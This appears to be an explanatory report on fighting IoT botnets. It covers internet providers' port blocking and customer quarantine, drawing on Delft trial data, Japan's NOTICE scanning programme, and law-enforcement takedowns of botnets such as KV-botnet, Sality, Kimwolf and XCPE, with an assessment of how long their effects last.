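Home equipment has a similar problem with port 7547, which is used for router management. A provider can solve this by accepting connections to the port only from its own management servers. Devices that listen on unusual ports are harder to cover with a list of blocked ports. A more thorough provider can block all incoming connections that the household did not request, unless the customer opts out. Households that share a public address generally have this protection already, but null-routing aimed at a neighbour can cut them off too.

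IPv6, the newer addressing scheme, can remove that protection because each device may have its own public address. *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (2025) found more than 21,000 cases in which the Windows file-sharing service was open on the address of a device inside a home but not on the home network's outer address. It also found more than 10,000 devices running exploitable versions of SSH, a remote-login service. There are too many possible IPv6 addresses to scan one by one, so attackers need another way to find the devices. A provider that blocks a port should block it under both addressing schemes, as Xfinity does for port 445.

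None of these blocks stops an attack that begins inside the home. KrebsOnSecurity reports that once Kimwolf has infected a TV box, it can scan the local network for more devices to infect. Traffic between a TV box and a camera in the same house normally goes no further than the home router, so the provider cannot filter it.

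## Quarantine of customers by internet providers

When filtering cannot reach an infected device, a provider can restrict the household's whole connection until somebody deals with the device. Quarantine requires more of customers than a port block does, but it can end an infection that filtering would only contain.

Most of the evidence comes from three studies of quarantine that researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands published in 2018 and 2019. The studies describe nearly identical rules at a medium-sized European provider, probably the same one, so they are closer to repeated studies of one system than to independent tests.

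### From a report to a release

*Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers between April and October 2017.

1. A security organisation noticed an infected machine, for example because it had contacted a sinkhole or attacked a honeypot, and sent the provider its address and the time.
2. The provider looked up which customer had that address at that time.
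3. The provider restricted the connection. When the customer tried to browse the web, a page of instructions appeared instead, and an email repeated them.
4. The customer looked for the infected device and tried to clean it.
5. The customer filled in a form describing what they had done, which restored the connection at once. Customers who needed help could ask the provider's staff to release them, and anyone who did neither got the connection back after 30 days.
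6. The provider checked new reports for the same customer. After two quarantines within 30 days, customers could no longer release themselves and had to go through the staff.

RFC 6561, a 2012 set of recommendations for internet providers, describes two ways to restrict a customer's connection. A strict walled garden blocks everything except a list of approved sites, while a leaky one blocks only traffic known to be malicious. The European provider used a strict one with 41 approved sites, including sites for clean-up tools, webmail and online banking.

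This provider could easily match addresses to customers because customers usually kept the same address for about a year, but matching is often much harder. Sombatruang, Caulfield and colleagues (2022), in *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT*, surveyed 27 Japanese providers, some of which said that changing addresses often made a match impossible. Some providers had no traffic logs to check, and others had too many to search in time. If several households share an address, the provider also needs the port number from the report and a record of which household was using that port. Without both, it could easily cut off the wrong household, so it should not quarantine anyone based on a shared address alone.

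Even a correct match may lead to the wrong person. Japanese providers pointed out that a landlord may hold the contract while a tenant owns the camera, or a parent may have signed up on behalf of a grown child.

### Finding the device and trusting the notice

A report of an infection usually identifies a household but not a device, because every device in the home shares the router's public address. Scans from outside the home only sometimes identify the device. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, combined existing scan data with their own scans of customers infected with Mirai, and identified a likely device for 124 of 343 customers (36%). The provider in the study therefore told customers that it could not detect which device was infected, and suggested they start with video recorders, security cameras and printers.

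Some customers misidentified the infected device. One unplugged a camera instead of the infected video recorder and ended up back in quarantine. About a third of the quarantined Mirai customers mentioned running antivirus software on a computer, which has no effect on an infected camera. These customers took longer to get rid of the infection, but about 90% of them had done so within two weeks, perhaps because many also disconnected a device.

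A provider can be more specific about a device that is vulnerable but not infected, because a device that accepts connections from the internet often shows its model on its login page. This doesn't help with a TV box that sits behind the router and accepts no outside connections.

Customers also have to decide whether the notice is genuine, because many scams start with an unexpected virus warning and instructions to follow. About 2% of the customers quarantined in 2017 asked the provider whether the notice was real, one of them by replying to the email he doubted.

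A scammer can copy a provider's quarantine page or email but normally can't cut off the victim's connection, so losing the connection is some evidence that the quarantine is real. The exception is an attacker who already controls the router, since malware such as DNSChanger, which misdirects web traffic, could display a fake quarantine page. Providers can make fake notices less useful to scammers by never asking for a password or payment on the real page, and by telling customers to confirm the quarantine through the phone number on their bill.

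### How much quarantine adds

In a randomised trial from November 2017 to April 2018, Çetin and colleagues assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days. They also tracked 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017 with an older version of the instructions.

The researchers looked for signs of Mirai in Shadowserver's infection reports, in honeypots and in traffic reaching about 300,000 unused addresses. Because an infected device can go unseen for days, they kept watching for 21 days after the 14-day period ended. They counted any customer who reappeared in those 21 days as still infected.

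| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine with new instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine with older instructions (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Most of the quarantined customers would have been clean after two weeks anyway. The clean-up rate was 18 percentage points higher with quarantine than in the group that received no notice, but the groups were so small that the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. Email had no observable effect, but the results are compatible with anything from no effect to a 20-point increase in the clean-up rate.

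Quarantine also worked faster. After five days, 88% of the customers quarantined with the new instructions were clean, compared with 60% of those who received no notice. Part of this difference may arise because a device in a strict walled garden can't send the traffic that reveals an infection, so it can look clean while still infected. Even so, quarantine stops the device from attacking others before the customer does anything.

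A later trial gives some support to these results. Verstegen (2019), in *Understanding the role of IoT end users in Mirai-like bot remediation*, randomly assigned 177 infected customers of the Dutch provider KPN to quarantine, email or no notice. Infections were 29% to 85% shorter in the quarantined group. Most customers who received instructions did not follow them, but many took other steps, so better wording may matter less than getting customers to act. The earlier trial also suggests this, since its new instructions did not perform significantly better than the old ones.

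### Why the devices stayed clean

Mirai disappears when a device restarts, which explains much of the clean-up among customers who received no notice. About 37% of the infections in that group appeared only once or twice and were gone within an hour. Restarting does not explain why so few devices became infected again. Of the 97 customers quarantined earlier in 2017, only five (5%) reappeared in the infection data in the next five months.

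Laboratory tests suggested that devices should have been reinfected almost immediately. The researchers infected seven vulnerable devices, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Mirai reinfected six of them, with average times ranging from 2 to 47 minutes depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after each failed attempt.

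The customers' own actions explain part of the gap. About 40% of those in quarantine told the provider that they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only received an email. Resetting the router to its factory settings, which the new instructions recommended, can also close ports that had left a device exposed. But most devices in the group without a notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for this. Verstegen could not rule out that rival malware had taken over some of the devices, in which case some that appeared clean would still have been infected.

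This possibility matters more now because Mirai has become less dominant. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) reports that by March 2026, only about 30% of the Japanese machines sending traffic to the Telnet port had Mirai's characteristics, although the others were compromised too. A provider that looks only for Mirai's pattern would miss most of these devices.

Some newer malware, such as Kimwolf, survives a restart. The best available guide to such infections is the 2017 field data, in which most customers had infected computers rather than cameras or routers. After their first quarantine, 73% of customers were clean for at least 30 days, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have been clean without quarantine. If restarting no longer removes the malware, fewer customers will get rid of it by accident, and the overall clean-up rate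 will probably fall. The advantage of quarantine over no notice could still grow, because unplugging a device works against any malware.

### What customers lose in the meantime

Most of the quarantines in 2017 lasted less than a day, but a quarter lasted more than three days, and 57 ran until they expired after a month. About 10% of the customers complained about the disruption and 3% threatened to leave. Many complaints came from people running small businesses over home connections, including shops, restaurants and a medical clinic. Payment terminals stopped working in some shops, and two owners said they had to close until the provider restored the connection.

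A strict walled garden could also block emergency calls, because many home phones now work over the internet and some mobile phones make calls over Wi-Fi where the signal is poor. A provider can exempt its own phone service fairly easily, but may not recognise calls made through another company. Medical alarms and video appointments with a doctor also work only if the provider allows them. The Delft researchers did not measure any of these harms, so the low complaint rate is not evidence that strict quarantine is safe for people who depend on such services.

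A leaky walled garden would avoid most of the danger by blocking only the infected device's known malicious traffic. The trials did not test one, though, and people probably act largely because they lose service. A reasonable compromise is to keep calls and health services working but block ordinary browsing and entertainment. Providers could also let customers register a medical need in advance, and should not quarantine anyone when no staff are available to release them. The European provider started no quarantines at weekends, but some customers still asked for help outside office hours.

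Letting customers release themselves limits the harm and, after a first quarantine, makes little difference to how many are clean. Two-thirds of the customers quarantined in 2017 released themselves the first time, and 71% of them were clean, compared with 75% of those whom staff released. The difference was larger after a second quarantine (48% against 63%), when some customers seem to have learned to submit the form without cleaning anything. The provider's rule of withdrawing self-release at the third quarantine is therefore sensible.

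### Release when the device cannot be fixed

Removing malware from an end-of-life router or camera does not fix the flaw it exploited, so the provider has to decide what else to require before restoring the connection.

| Condition for release | Effect on an end-of-life device | How the provider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Removes malware that runs only in memory; the device stays vulnerable | Only by waiting for new reports |
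| New password | Stops password guessing but not exploits | By trying common passwords, where the law allows |
| Closed port | Stops attacks from the internet through that port, but not from inside the home | By scanning the port |
| Disconnection | Removes the risk for as long as the device stays unplugged | Difficult, because a device that is switched off looks the same |
| Replacement | Removes the old flaws if the new device still gets updates | By identifying the new model or asking for a receipt |

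The closest test of these conditions involved customers whose devices were vulnerable but not known to be infected. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied 1,688 such customers in late 2017. Only 113 had open resolvers, servers that look up internet names for anyone who asks, while the other 1,575 had exposed multicast DNS (mDNS), a service that devices use to find one another on a home network. Attackers can use either service in reflection attacks, which mostly harm people other than the customer, as attacks from hijacked routers do.

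The provider could quarantine up to 100 customers at a time and sent notices for these problems only once a week, so whether a customer received a notice, and which kind, depended partly on chance. The researchers counted a problem as fixed if the customer did not appear in any of Shadowserver's daily scans in January 2018.

- Of 247 customers who went into quarantine and received no separate email notice, 87% fixed the problem.
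- Of 169 who received only emails, 75% did.
- Of 1,000 who received no notice of any kind, 53% did.

The remaining customers received both treatments, or a notice about another problem. The comparison probably understates the notices' effect. Nearly 30% of the customers without a notice appeared in the scans only once, compared with fewer than 1% of the notified customers, perhaps because someone had briefly connected a device. Leaving out these brief appearances would reduce the 53% to roughly a third. Some of the unnotified customers had also changed address, which made their devices look fixed when they were not.

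These results are good evidence that customers will close a port when their provider insists. They are much weaker evidence about whether customers would replace a device, because nobody had to buy anything. Customers typically fixed the problem by taking the device offline or turning off the router's DMZ, a setting that exposes one device in the home to all incoming connections.

About 16% of notified customers did not want to change the settings that left the port open, usually because they would lose something they used, such as online games or remote viewing of their security camera. One had paid a technician to set up the router that way. About 11% complained about the disruption, and some thought quarantine was too strong a response to a mere vulnerability.

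That complaint has some merit, since email alone achieved most of the improvement with much less inconvenience. A provider could start by emailing the customer about a vulnerable device and use quarantine only if the customer doesn't respond. Eighty customers in the study received both kinds of notice on different days, and 81% of them eventually fixed the problem, even though the first notice had not been enough. The case for immediate quarantine is much stronger when a device is already attacking other people.

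For most end-of-life cameras and storage boxes, the best condition for releasing a customer from quarantine is that the device's port is closed to the internet. Closing it costs the customer nothing, leaves the device usable at home and is easy to check. The European provider's staff sometimes asked for evidence of a clean-up, such as an antivirus log, but the provider did not check customers who released themselves. Nearly 8% of the customers notified about a vulnerability asked the provider to test whether they had fixed it. A provider could scan the connection from within its own network before releasing the customer.

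An end-of-life router is harder to deal with, because disconnecting it leaves the household offline. If the flaw is in remote administration, turning that feature off may be enough. If the customer can't do this, the provider can block unrequested incoming connections to the household until a supported router replaces the old one. Such a block would not be effective against Kimwolf, which reaches TV boxes through proxy software already running in the home. An infected TV box with no fix available has to be unplugged, and the provider can watch for further contact with known control servers. Replacement should be compulsory only when nothing less works, especially for households that would struggle to pay for it.

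### Scanning and warning without quarantine

Japan has tried to reach owners without restricting their connections. Its national programme, NOTICE, began in February 2019, after a change in the law allowed NICT, a government research institute, to survey vulnerable devices. NICT looks for devices with weak passwords and gives their addresses to internet providers, which identify the customers and warn them. Since 2024, it has also looked for infected devices, devices whose firmware has serious flaws, and devices that attackers could use in reflection attacks.

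*IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (高嶋, 2026), a NICT presentation, lists 96 internet providers and 10 device makers as participants in NOTICE. *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* (衛藤, 2025), by the director of NICT's observation centre, reports that NOTICE detected as many as 1,011 Mirai-infected devices in a day in April 2025. That figure includes only infections the programme found, and a device that changed address could be counted more than once. It does not measure how many owners responded to a warning.

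Several findings suggest that the response will be modest. Japanese providers told Sombatruang and colleagues that they relied largely on email accounts created when customers signed up, which most customers rarely or never check. Some small providers tried phone calls and home visits, but these did not always reach people. Customers who received a warning were often unconvinced because their vulnerable device had not yet caused them trouble. Emails sent under NOTICE will probably get worse results than the European provider's did, because that provider mostly used addresses its customers had supplied.

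Japanese providers can't quarantine a customer when a warning fails, because the law protecting the secrecy of communications bars them from running walled gardens. In the survey, 58% said permission to restrict customers' traffic would encourage them to do more. The government has since become more concerned about hijacked home devices. In July 2026, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) reported that attacks through residential proxies accounted for about 3 billion yen of online banking fraud losses in 2024.

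A website where people check their own connections avoids the problem of matching addresses to customers. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a free one that Yokohama National University launched in February 2022. The service checks whether the visitor's address has sent traffic to honeypots or unused addresses in the past 24 hours. It also scans for exposed devices, tries to identify their models and looks up known flaws. If a device is no longer supported, the service advises the owner to replace it.

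By May 2024, 114,747 people had used the service. It found vulnerable devices for 417 of them and infections for 171, fewer than NOTICE detected on its busiest day in April 2025. People who visit such a site are probably more careful than average, so the service is unlikely to reach many of the owners whose devices cause the most trouble.

| | Infected | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the problem | 171 | 417 |
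| Came back for a valid second check | 67 | 151 |
| Second check found an improvement | 59 | 75 |
| Improvement as a share of all users with the problem | 35% | 18% |

Among users who came back, 88% of infections had gone, but this is weak evidence that the service helped because there was no comparison group. In the Dutch-led trial, 74% of Mirai infections disappeared within two weeks even though the customers were not notified. The lower figure for vulnerable devices is more informative, since a restart does not close a port or update firmware. Some people fixed their devices without returning, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the last row.

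A follow-up survey points to replacement cost as one reason end-of-life devices are especially difficult to deal with. Twenty respondents had not tried to fix their vulnerable devices, though none thought a fix was unnecessary. Six of them cited the cost of replacement, and five of those six had end-of-life devices. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that quarantining such people until they buy a new device would punish them for being unable to pay.

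In a larger survey of 4,103 users, 325 complained that the service's emails seemed untrustworthy, often because a reminder with a link looked like phishing. Another 138 had doubts about the website. Self-checks could be more useful as part of quarantine, when the provider already has the customer's attention. A customer could scan for an open port immediately after closing it, but would have to wait for an infection test that relies on the past day's traffic.

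### Why few providers quarantine customers

A provider that quarantines customers has to answer their calls and risks losing them, while much of the benefit goes to attack targets on other networks. In the Mirai trial, about half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an email. Çetin and colleagues describe the competition among providers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every provider might gain if all used quarantine but each has a reason to leave it to the others. Only a small share of providers had walled gardens when the Delft studies came out.

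The workload could become very large. Suppose a provider has two million households and 1% of them have an infected TV box. With room for 100 households in quarantine and an average stay of three days, the provider would need 600 days to get through all 20,000. If half of them contacted the help desk, it would have to deal with 10,000 people. The provider could expand the walled garden, but would still need staff to help customers find the right device. (The money cost per case belongs with the other costs of protection.)

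Incomplete detection currently limits both the benefit of quarantine and the provider's workload. During the Mirai trial, monitoring of unused addresses found about 150 infected addresses a day on the provider's network, but the provider acted on reports from Shadowserver, which listed only about a tenth as many. More complete reports would let the provider reach more infected households but would also bring more complaints and calls.

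In the Japanese survey, money appeared to be only part of the problem. Providers cited a shortage of skilled staff (44%), difficulty persuading executives (44%) and budgets (37%) as barriers. Half said government subsidies would encourage them to invest more in securing customers' devices, and about as many chose public recognition. None chose passing the cost on to customers, although the customers surveyed were willing to pay something for monitoring and filtering.

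Requiring quarantine by every provider would remove the competitive disadvantage of acting alone, though it would need rules on due process and net neutrality. A regulator could start with the networks that have the most infections for their size, since Noroozian and colleagues found that the number of Mirai infections could differ a thousandfold between providers with similar numbers of customers.

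## Botnet takedowns

A takedown tries to take a whole botnet away from its operator at once, whereas quarantine deals with infected devices one household at a time. This usually means seizing the servers or domain names the operator uses to control the botnet. One operation can cut the operator off from millions of devices in a day without anyone having to find their owners. But the devices usually stay online with the same flaws, so the benefit lasts only until the old operator or a new one infects them again.

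### The parts of a takedown

Investigators start by mapping how the bots receive commands. They run the malware on a test machine, record which addresses it contacts, and read its code for backup routes. Missing one backup can undo the takedown. Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, had four control channels, one of them hidden in the titles of Google Calendar events. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* reports that the security company CrowdStrike and its partners had to cut all four at the same time, because any channel left running would have let the operators rebuild quickly.

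The next step is usually to seize domains and servers. Much malware finds its control server by looking up a domain name, and a court can order the company that manages the name to hand it over. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes two systems, QScan and QTRouter, that a Chinese contractor ran for state hackers. Both had domains written permanently into their code, which made the systems vulnerable to domain seizures. Other operators prepare for seizures. Glupteba's bots could get new instructions from data on the Bitcoin blockchain, and Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* predicted that the operators would use this to try to regain control.

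Defenders can then point a seized domain at a sinkhole. The bots keep connecting to it, and internet providers can use the sinkhole's records to find customers with infected devices, but the malware stays on those devices.

With a court's approval, police can also send infected devices commands that delete the malware. This does not fix the vulnerability, and police sometimes clean only the devices most important to the botnet. The US Justice Department did this with Cyclops Blink, a Russian military intelligence botnet, removing the malware only from the devices that controlled the others. It told owners that they still had to fix the vulnerability themselves.

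Arrests serve a different purpose. An operator who loses every server still has the code, the customers and the knowledge to start again.

Four recent operations combined these methods in different ways.

| Operation | What defenders took | Machines cut off | What stayed on them | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-botnet, December 2023 | Malware on US routers; control servers | Hundreds of routers | Flaws that nobody will patch | Operators tried to rebuild within days |
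| Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others, March 2026 | Domains and servers | Up to three million or more | Malware and flaws | Rivals were already competing for the devices |
| Sality, August 2026 | Domains, and the bots' lists of one another | Over 15,000 | Malware, including a program that steals cryptocurrency | The operator would need new malware to start again |
| XCPE, October 2026 | Domains and servers | 1.3 million, plus an estimated 10 million through affiliates | A backdoor in the firmware | Too early to tell |

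### Cleaning routers that stay vulnerable

The KV-botnet operation shows that police can remove malware from devices that can't be patched. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state group that targeted American water and power operators, used the botnet to hide the origin of its intrusions. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes hundreds of infected US routers, the vast majority of them Cisco and NetGear models past their end-of-life dates. The FBI deleted the malware from the routers and blocked their communication with the devices that controlled the botnet.

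That protection disappears when the owner restarts the router. A restart also removes the malware, which ran only in memory, but leaves the router as vulnerable as before the first infection. The FBI notified owners, in some cases through their internet providers, and urged them to replace the routers.

The operators noticed almost immediately. A judge signed the first warrant on 6 December, and the operators spent eight hours on 8 December and ten hours the next day trying to reinfect devices. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that they had contacted 3,045 devices by 11 December. About 2,150 of these were NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, roughly a third of all those online worldwide.

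Lumen calculated a reinfection rate of 20.69% by counting the devices that communicated with the operators' server on more than one day that month, which were 630 of the 3,045. This figure does not measure how many of the cleaned routers became infected again, because repeated contact is not proof of infection and many of the 3,045 devices were probably never part of the FBI's operation. The FBI had cleaned only hundreds of routers, all in the United States.

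The operators' attempt to rebuild the botnet seems to have failed, at least at first. They had switched on backup servers around 5 December, but Lumen null-routed these in early January and saw no new control servers for the rest of that month. Deleting the malware might have achieved much less if Lumen had not kept watching for replacements.

JDY, a neighbouring part of the botnet that the operators used mainly to scan for targets, recovered. The FBI apparently left it alone. It shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024, perhaps because the operators were busy elsewhere and Lumen had null-routed its servers too. *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that it was back above 1,500 by June 2026. Uren writes that JDY has more than doubled since the takedown, which is consistent with that figure.

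### Breaking a peer-to-peer network

The bots in a peer-to-peer botnet pass orders to one another, so defenders have no central server to seize and no single domain to redirect. Sality survived for 23 years this way. It infects program files on computers, not routers, but defenders face the same problem when a router botnet uses this design.

Each Sality bot kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that accepted connections from the internet and relayed messages. Every 40 minutes, the bot checked whether they still answered. It raised the reputation of those that did and lowered the reputation of the others, which eventually dropped off the list if they kept failing to answer.

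The bots never checked who their peers were. Any machine that was reachable and followed the protocol could join, and CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the company used this on 31 August 2026:

1. CrowdStrike's machines joined the network as apparently ordinary peers.
2. They manipulated the regular checks so that bots struck the real super peers from their lists.
3. They put sinkholes in the empty places, starting with the lists of the super peers themselves, since these carried most of the communication.
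4. Most other bots sat behind a firewall or home router and could not be contacted directly. CrowdStrike waited for them to contact a sinkhole during a routine check, then emptied their lists too.

At the same time, authorities in the United States and Europe acted against the domains that supplied Sality's downloads. Otherwise, a bot that already had a list of download addresses could have fetched more malware while the defenders were still isolating it.

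Sality's operator can't easily repair the weakness because the malware spreads by attaching itself to program files, so a new version would compete with the old one for the same files instead of replacing it. The method would not work against a botnet that checks the identity of its peers, as a newer one might. Sality is good evidence that defenders can break some peer-to-peer botnets, but not that they can break all of them. CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner called the Sality takeover the company's most complex, according to The Record.

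The operation cut the operator off from the infected machines but did not clean them. Sality's bots accepted new programs only if the operator had signed them with a secret key, so defenders probably could not have used the network to deliver a removal tool. Malware that Sality had already installed is still active. For the past eight years, this malware has mostly been a program that detects when the user copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with one of the operator's. The operator may therefore still be receiving stolen money from these machines.

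The takedown also came late. CyberScoop reports that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime, and only about 15,000 were left to isolate. The rest must have left the botnet for other reasons, such as antivirus software removing the malware or owners retiring their computers.

### Several botnets, one pool of devices

Aisuru and Kimwolf relied more on control servers, which made seizure practical. On 19 March 2026, American investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure belonging to them and to two similar botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators on the same day. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives a combined total of more than three million infected devices. It does not report how many of them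 the seizures cut off. It also describes no removal of malware, and Kimwolf's malware survives a restart.

Rival botnets were already targeting the same devices. A day before the seizures, researchers at Nokia Deepfield reported a new Mirai variant that had infected tens of thousands of Android TV boxes and was deleting competing malware, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) had also reported several new botnets copying Kimwolf's method of reaching devices inside homes. Taking down a dominant botnet can help its rivals, because the botnet stops defending the devices it has infected.

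Cloudflare credits the March operation with the drop in the largest attacks between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the seizures took place before the second quarter began, so their immediate effect should already have been visible in that quarter's figure. The timing fits at least as well with Canadian police's arrest of a man accused of operating Kimwolf on 20 May, reported by Krebs on Security. The total number of attacks rose, so the operations may have made the largest attacks rarer without reducing the number of attackers.

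### Malware that comes with the product

The boxes in the XCPE botnet were sold with malware already installed, so attackers did not need to exploit a flaw. In *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes with high confidence that the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong, built the backdoor and sold access to criminals. The criminals used the boxes for advertising fraud and as residential proxies.

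Google and its partners took down the botnet in late October 2026, using legal action against Videostrong's domains and servers. They also targeted the domains of Videostrong's criminal customers. Google expects that step to cut off at least 10 million more devices, because those customers had also infected devices by other routes. Nobody has yet published how many devices were actually cut off.

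IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) explains that owners can't get rid of the backdoor by uninstalling it, because it reinstalls itself from a protected part of the device's storage at the next restart. The backdoor can install apps, run commands and capture the screen, so the box remains dangerous if anyone regains control of the channel it listens to.

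The defenders therefore need to keep the seized domains for as long as the boxes are in use. If owners retired 10% of the remaining boxes each year, about 450,000 of the 1.3 million would still be online after ten years. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a study of police action against attack-for-hire websites, notes that some seized domains go back on sale, and criminals can buy them. A criminal who bought an XCPE domain might be able to take over the boxes that still contact it, unless the malware checks who is sending commands.

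Google also tried to reduce the supply of infected boxes. It banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices and changed its certification tests, which Videostrong had evaded by loading the malware only after a box's first start. Unlike seizing a domain, these steps could prevent some future infections. But a ban on making certified devices doesn't stop a company from selling uncertified ones. According to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), all of the more than 10 million devices in BadBox 2.0, another botnet that used preinstalled malware, were uncertified.

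### How long the effects last

The best measurements of takedowns come from police action against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Vu and colleagues studied two waves of website seizures. Some of the researchers had helped the police prepare the operation, which makes their finding that it had only a modest effect more credible.

In the first wave, on 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters. Twenty-five returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours, and 23 never came back. The sites that returned attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals had. The second wave, in May 2023, hit 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours.

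The researchers estimated the effect on attacks by modelling weekly counts from four sources, adjusting for season and long-term trend. In their model, a takedown multiplies the expected number of attacks by *e*^*b*, where *b* is an estimated coefficient. For one network of honeypots, *b* was −0.499, which gives a multiplier of 0.61, or a 39% fall. The same conversion gives the other estimates for the first wave.

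| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before and after | Estimated fall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| Netscout customers' alerts (UDP attacks only) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| Booters' own statistics | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5% to 20% |

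The fall lasted six weeks at most. Some of it may have been seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. When the researchers applied the same model to Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, they found falls of 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in Netscout's UDP data, about as large as those after the seizures. The other two sources showed no significant drop that year. The May wave had no significant effect in any of the four sources. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that an earlier seizure of 15 booters, in December 2018, also reduced attack traffic only temporarily.

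A botnet should be harder to restore than a booter. A booter's owner can buy a new domain and announce it to customers on Telegram, but a bot programmed to contact only the seized domain can't find the new one, so the operator has to infect the device again. Booters also get much of their attack traffic from reflection, which doesn't require a botnet, and Netscout's data showed no significant fall in the TCP attacks that can't be attributed to reflection. The six-week figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular botnet will stay down.

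It may be a better guide to how soon total attacks recover, since customers can switch to another supplier. For example, after Google disrupted the IPIDEA residential proxy network in January 2026, proxy companies that had lost devices bought capacity from competitors and resold it, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026).

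Evidence about infected devices covers longer periods. Vu and colleagues cite research showing that millions of machines were still infected years after defenders sinkholed the Conficker botnet, despite an extensive clean-up. Many routers were also still compromised two years after the disruption of VPNFilter. If so many owners didn't remove known malware, few probably replaced a vulnerable device because of a takedown.

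Glupteba is at best a weak counterexample. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports that the number of infected machines Google observed had fallen by 78% a year after its action. Google was evaluating its own operation without a comparison group, and the operators had resumed activity on some other platforms and devices. Glupteba also mainly infected Windows computers, which often have antivirus software and automatic updates. An end-of-life router has neither, so its infection is less likely to disappear on its own.

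The claim that takedowns delay attacks without reducing the number of vulnerable devices is well supported. The main uncertainty is how long the delay lasts.

### When a replacement is cheap

Suppose a takedown reduces attacks by a share *a* for *R* weeks, and police carry one out every *N* weeks. If each effect ends before the next operation, the average reduction is

*a* × *R* / *N*.

If each takedown cut attacks by 30% for six weeks, one a year would prevent about 3.5% of the year's attacks. Keeping attacks 30% lower all year would take about nine takedowns. If attackers could recover in a week, it would take 52, and police would struggle to keep up. Uren notes that KV-botnet had run for nearly two years before it was disrupted, and Raptor Train, another Chinese network, for more than four.

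A takedown leaves behind some of what an operator needs to rebuild a botnet. The contractor behind QScan had a database containing nearly a decade of internet scans, which it used to find suitable targets whenever a new vulnerability appeared. Seizing QScan's domains would not erase a copy of that database. A newcomer can also build a botnet from Mirai's published source code.

A new operator often lacks a way into devices that rivals haven't already taken. If cheap vulnerability discovery provides one, *R* could shrink from weeks to days for botnets built from old routers and cameras. It would shrink less for operators who depend on paying customers, because a new botnet would not restore their reputation.

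A short interruption can still be worthwhile. Vu and colleagues give the example of Christmas and school holidays, when attacks on games are common. Briefly cutting off a state hacking group during a crisis could also matter a great deal.

### What makes an operation last

The most durable improvement in the Kimwolf case came from fixing a weakness in residential proxy services that had let the botnet reach devices inside homes. After the security firm Synthient published the weakness in January 2026, dozens of proxy companies fixed it, which helped break the botnet into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). The fixes protected TV boxes without any change to the boxes' own software, though not all of them, since copycat botnets kept using similar methods. A few dozen companies are much easier to persuade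 than millions of owners, so investigators should look for a shared weakness like this one before they seize anything.

Arrests seem to help most when a botnet depends on one person. Researchers disabled the Waledac botnet in September 2010, and its successor, Kelihos, appeared three months later. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* describes how defenders took over Kelihos several times and how it came back sturdier each time. This series of botnets ended in April 2017, when American authorities disabled the fifth version of Kelihos and police arrested Pyotr Levashov. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* names Levashov as the main operator of Kelihos, Waledac and an earlier botnet, Storm. An arrest is less likely to stop new versions from appearing when anyone can download the code, as with Mirai.

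Police can also try to reduce demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, according to earlier research that Vu and colleagues describe. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, but their effect faded soon after they ended. This approach suits teenagers who buy attacks on rival gamers but would not deter a state intelligence service.

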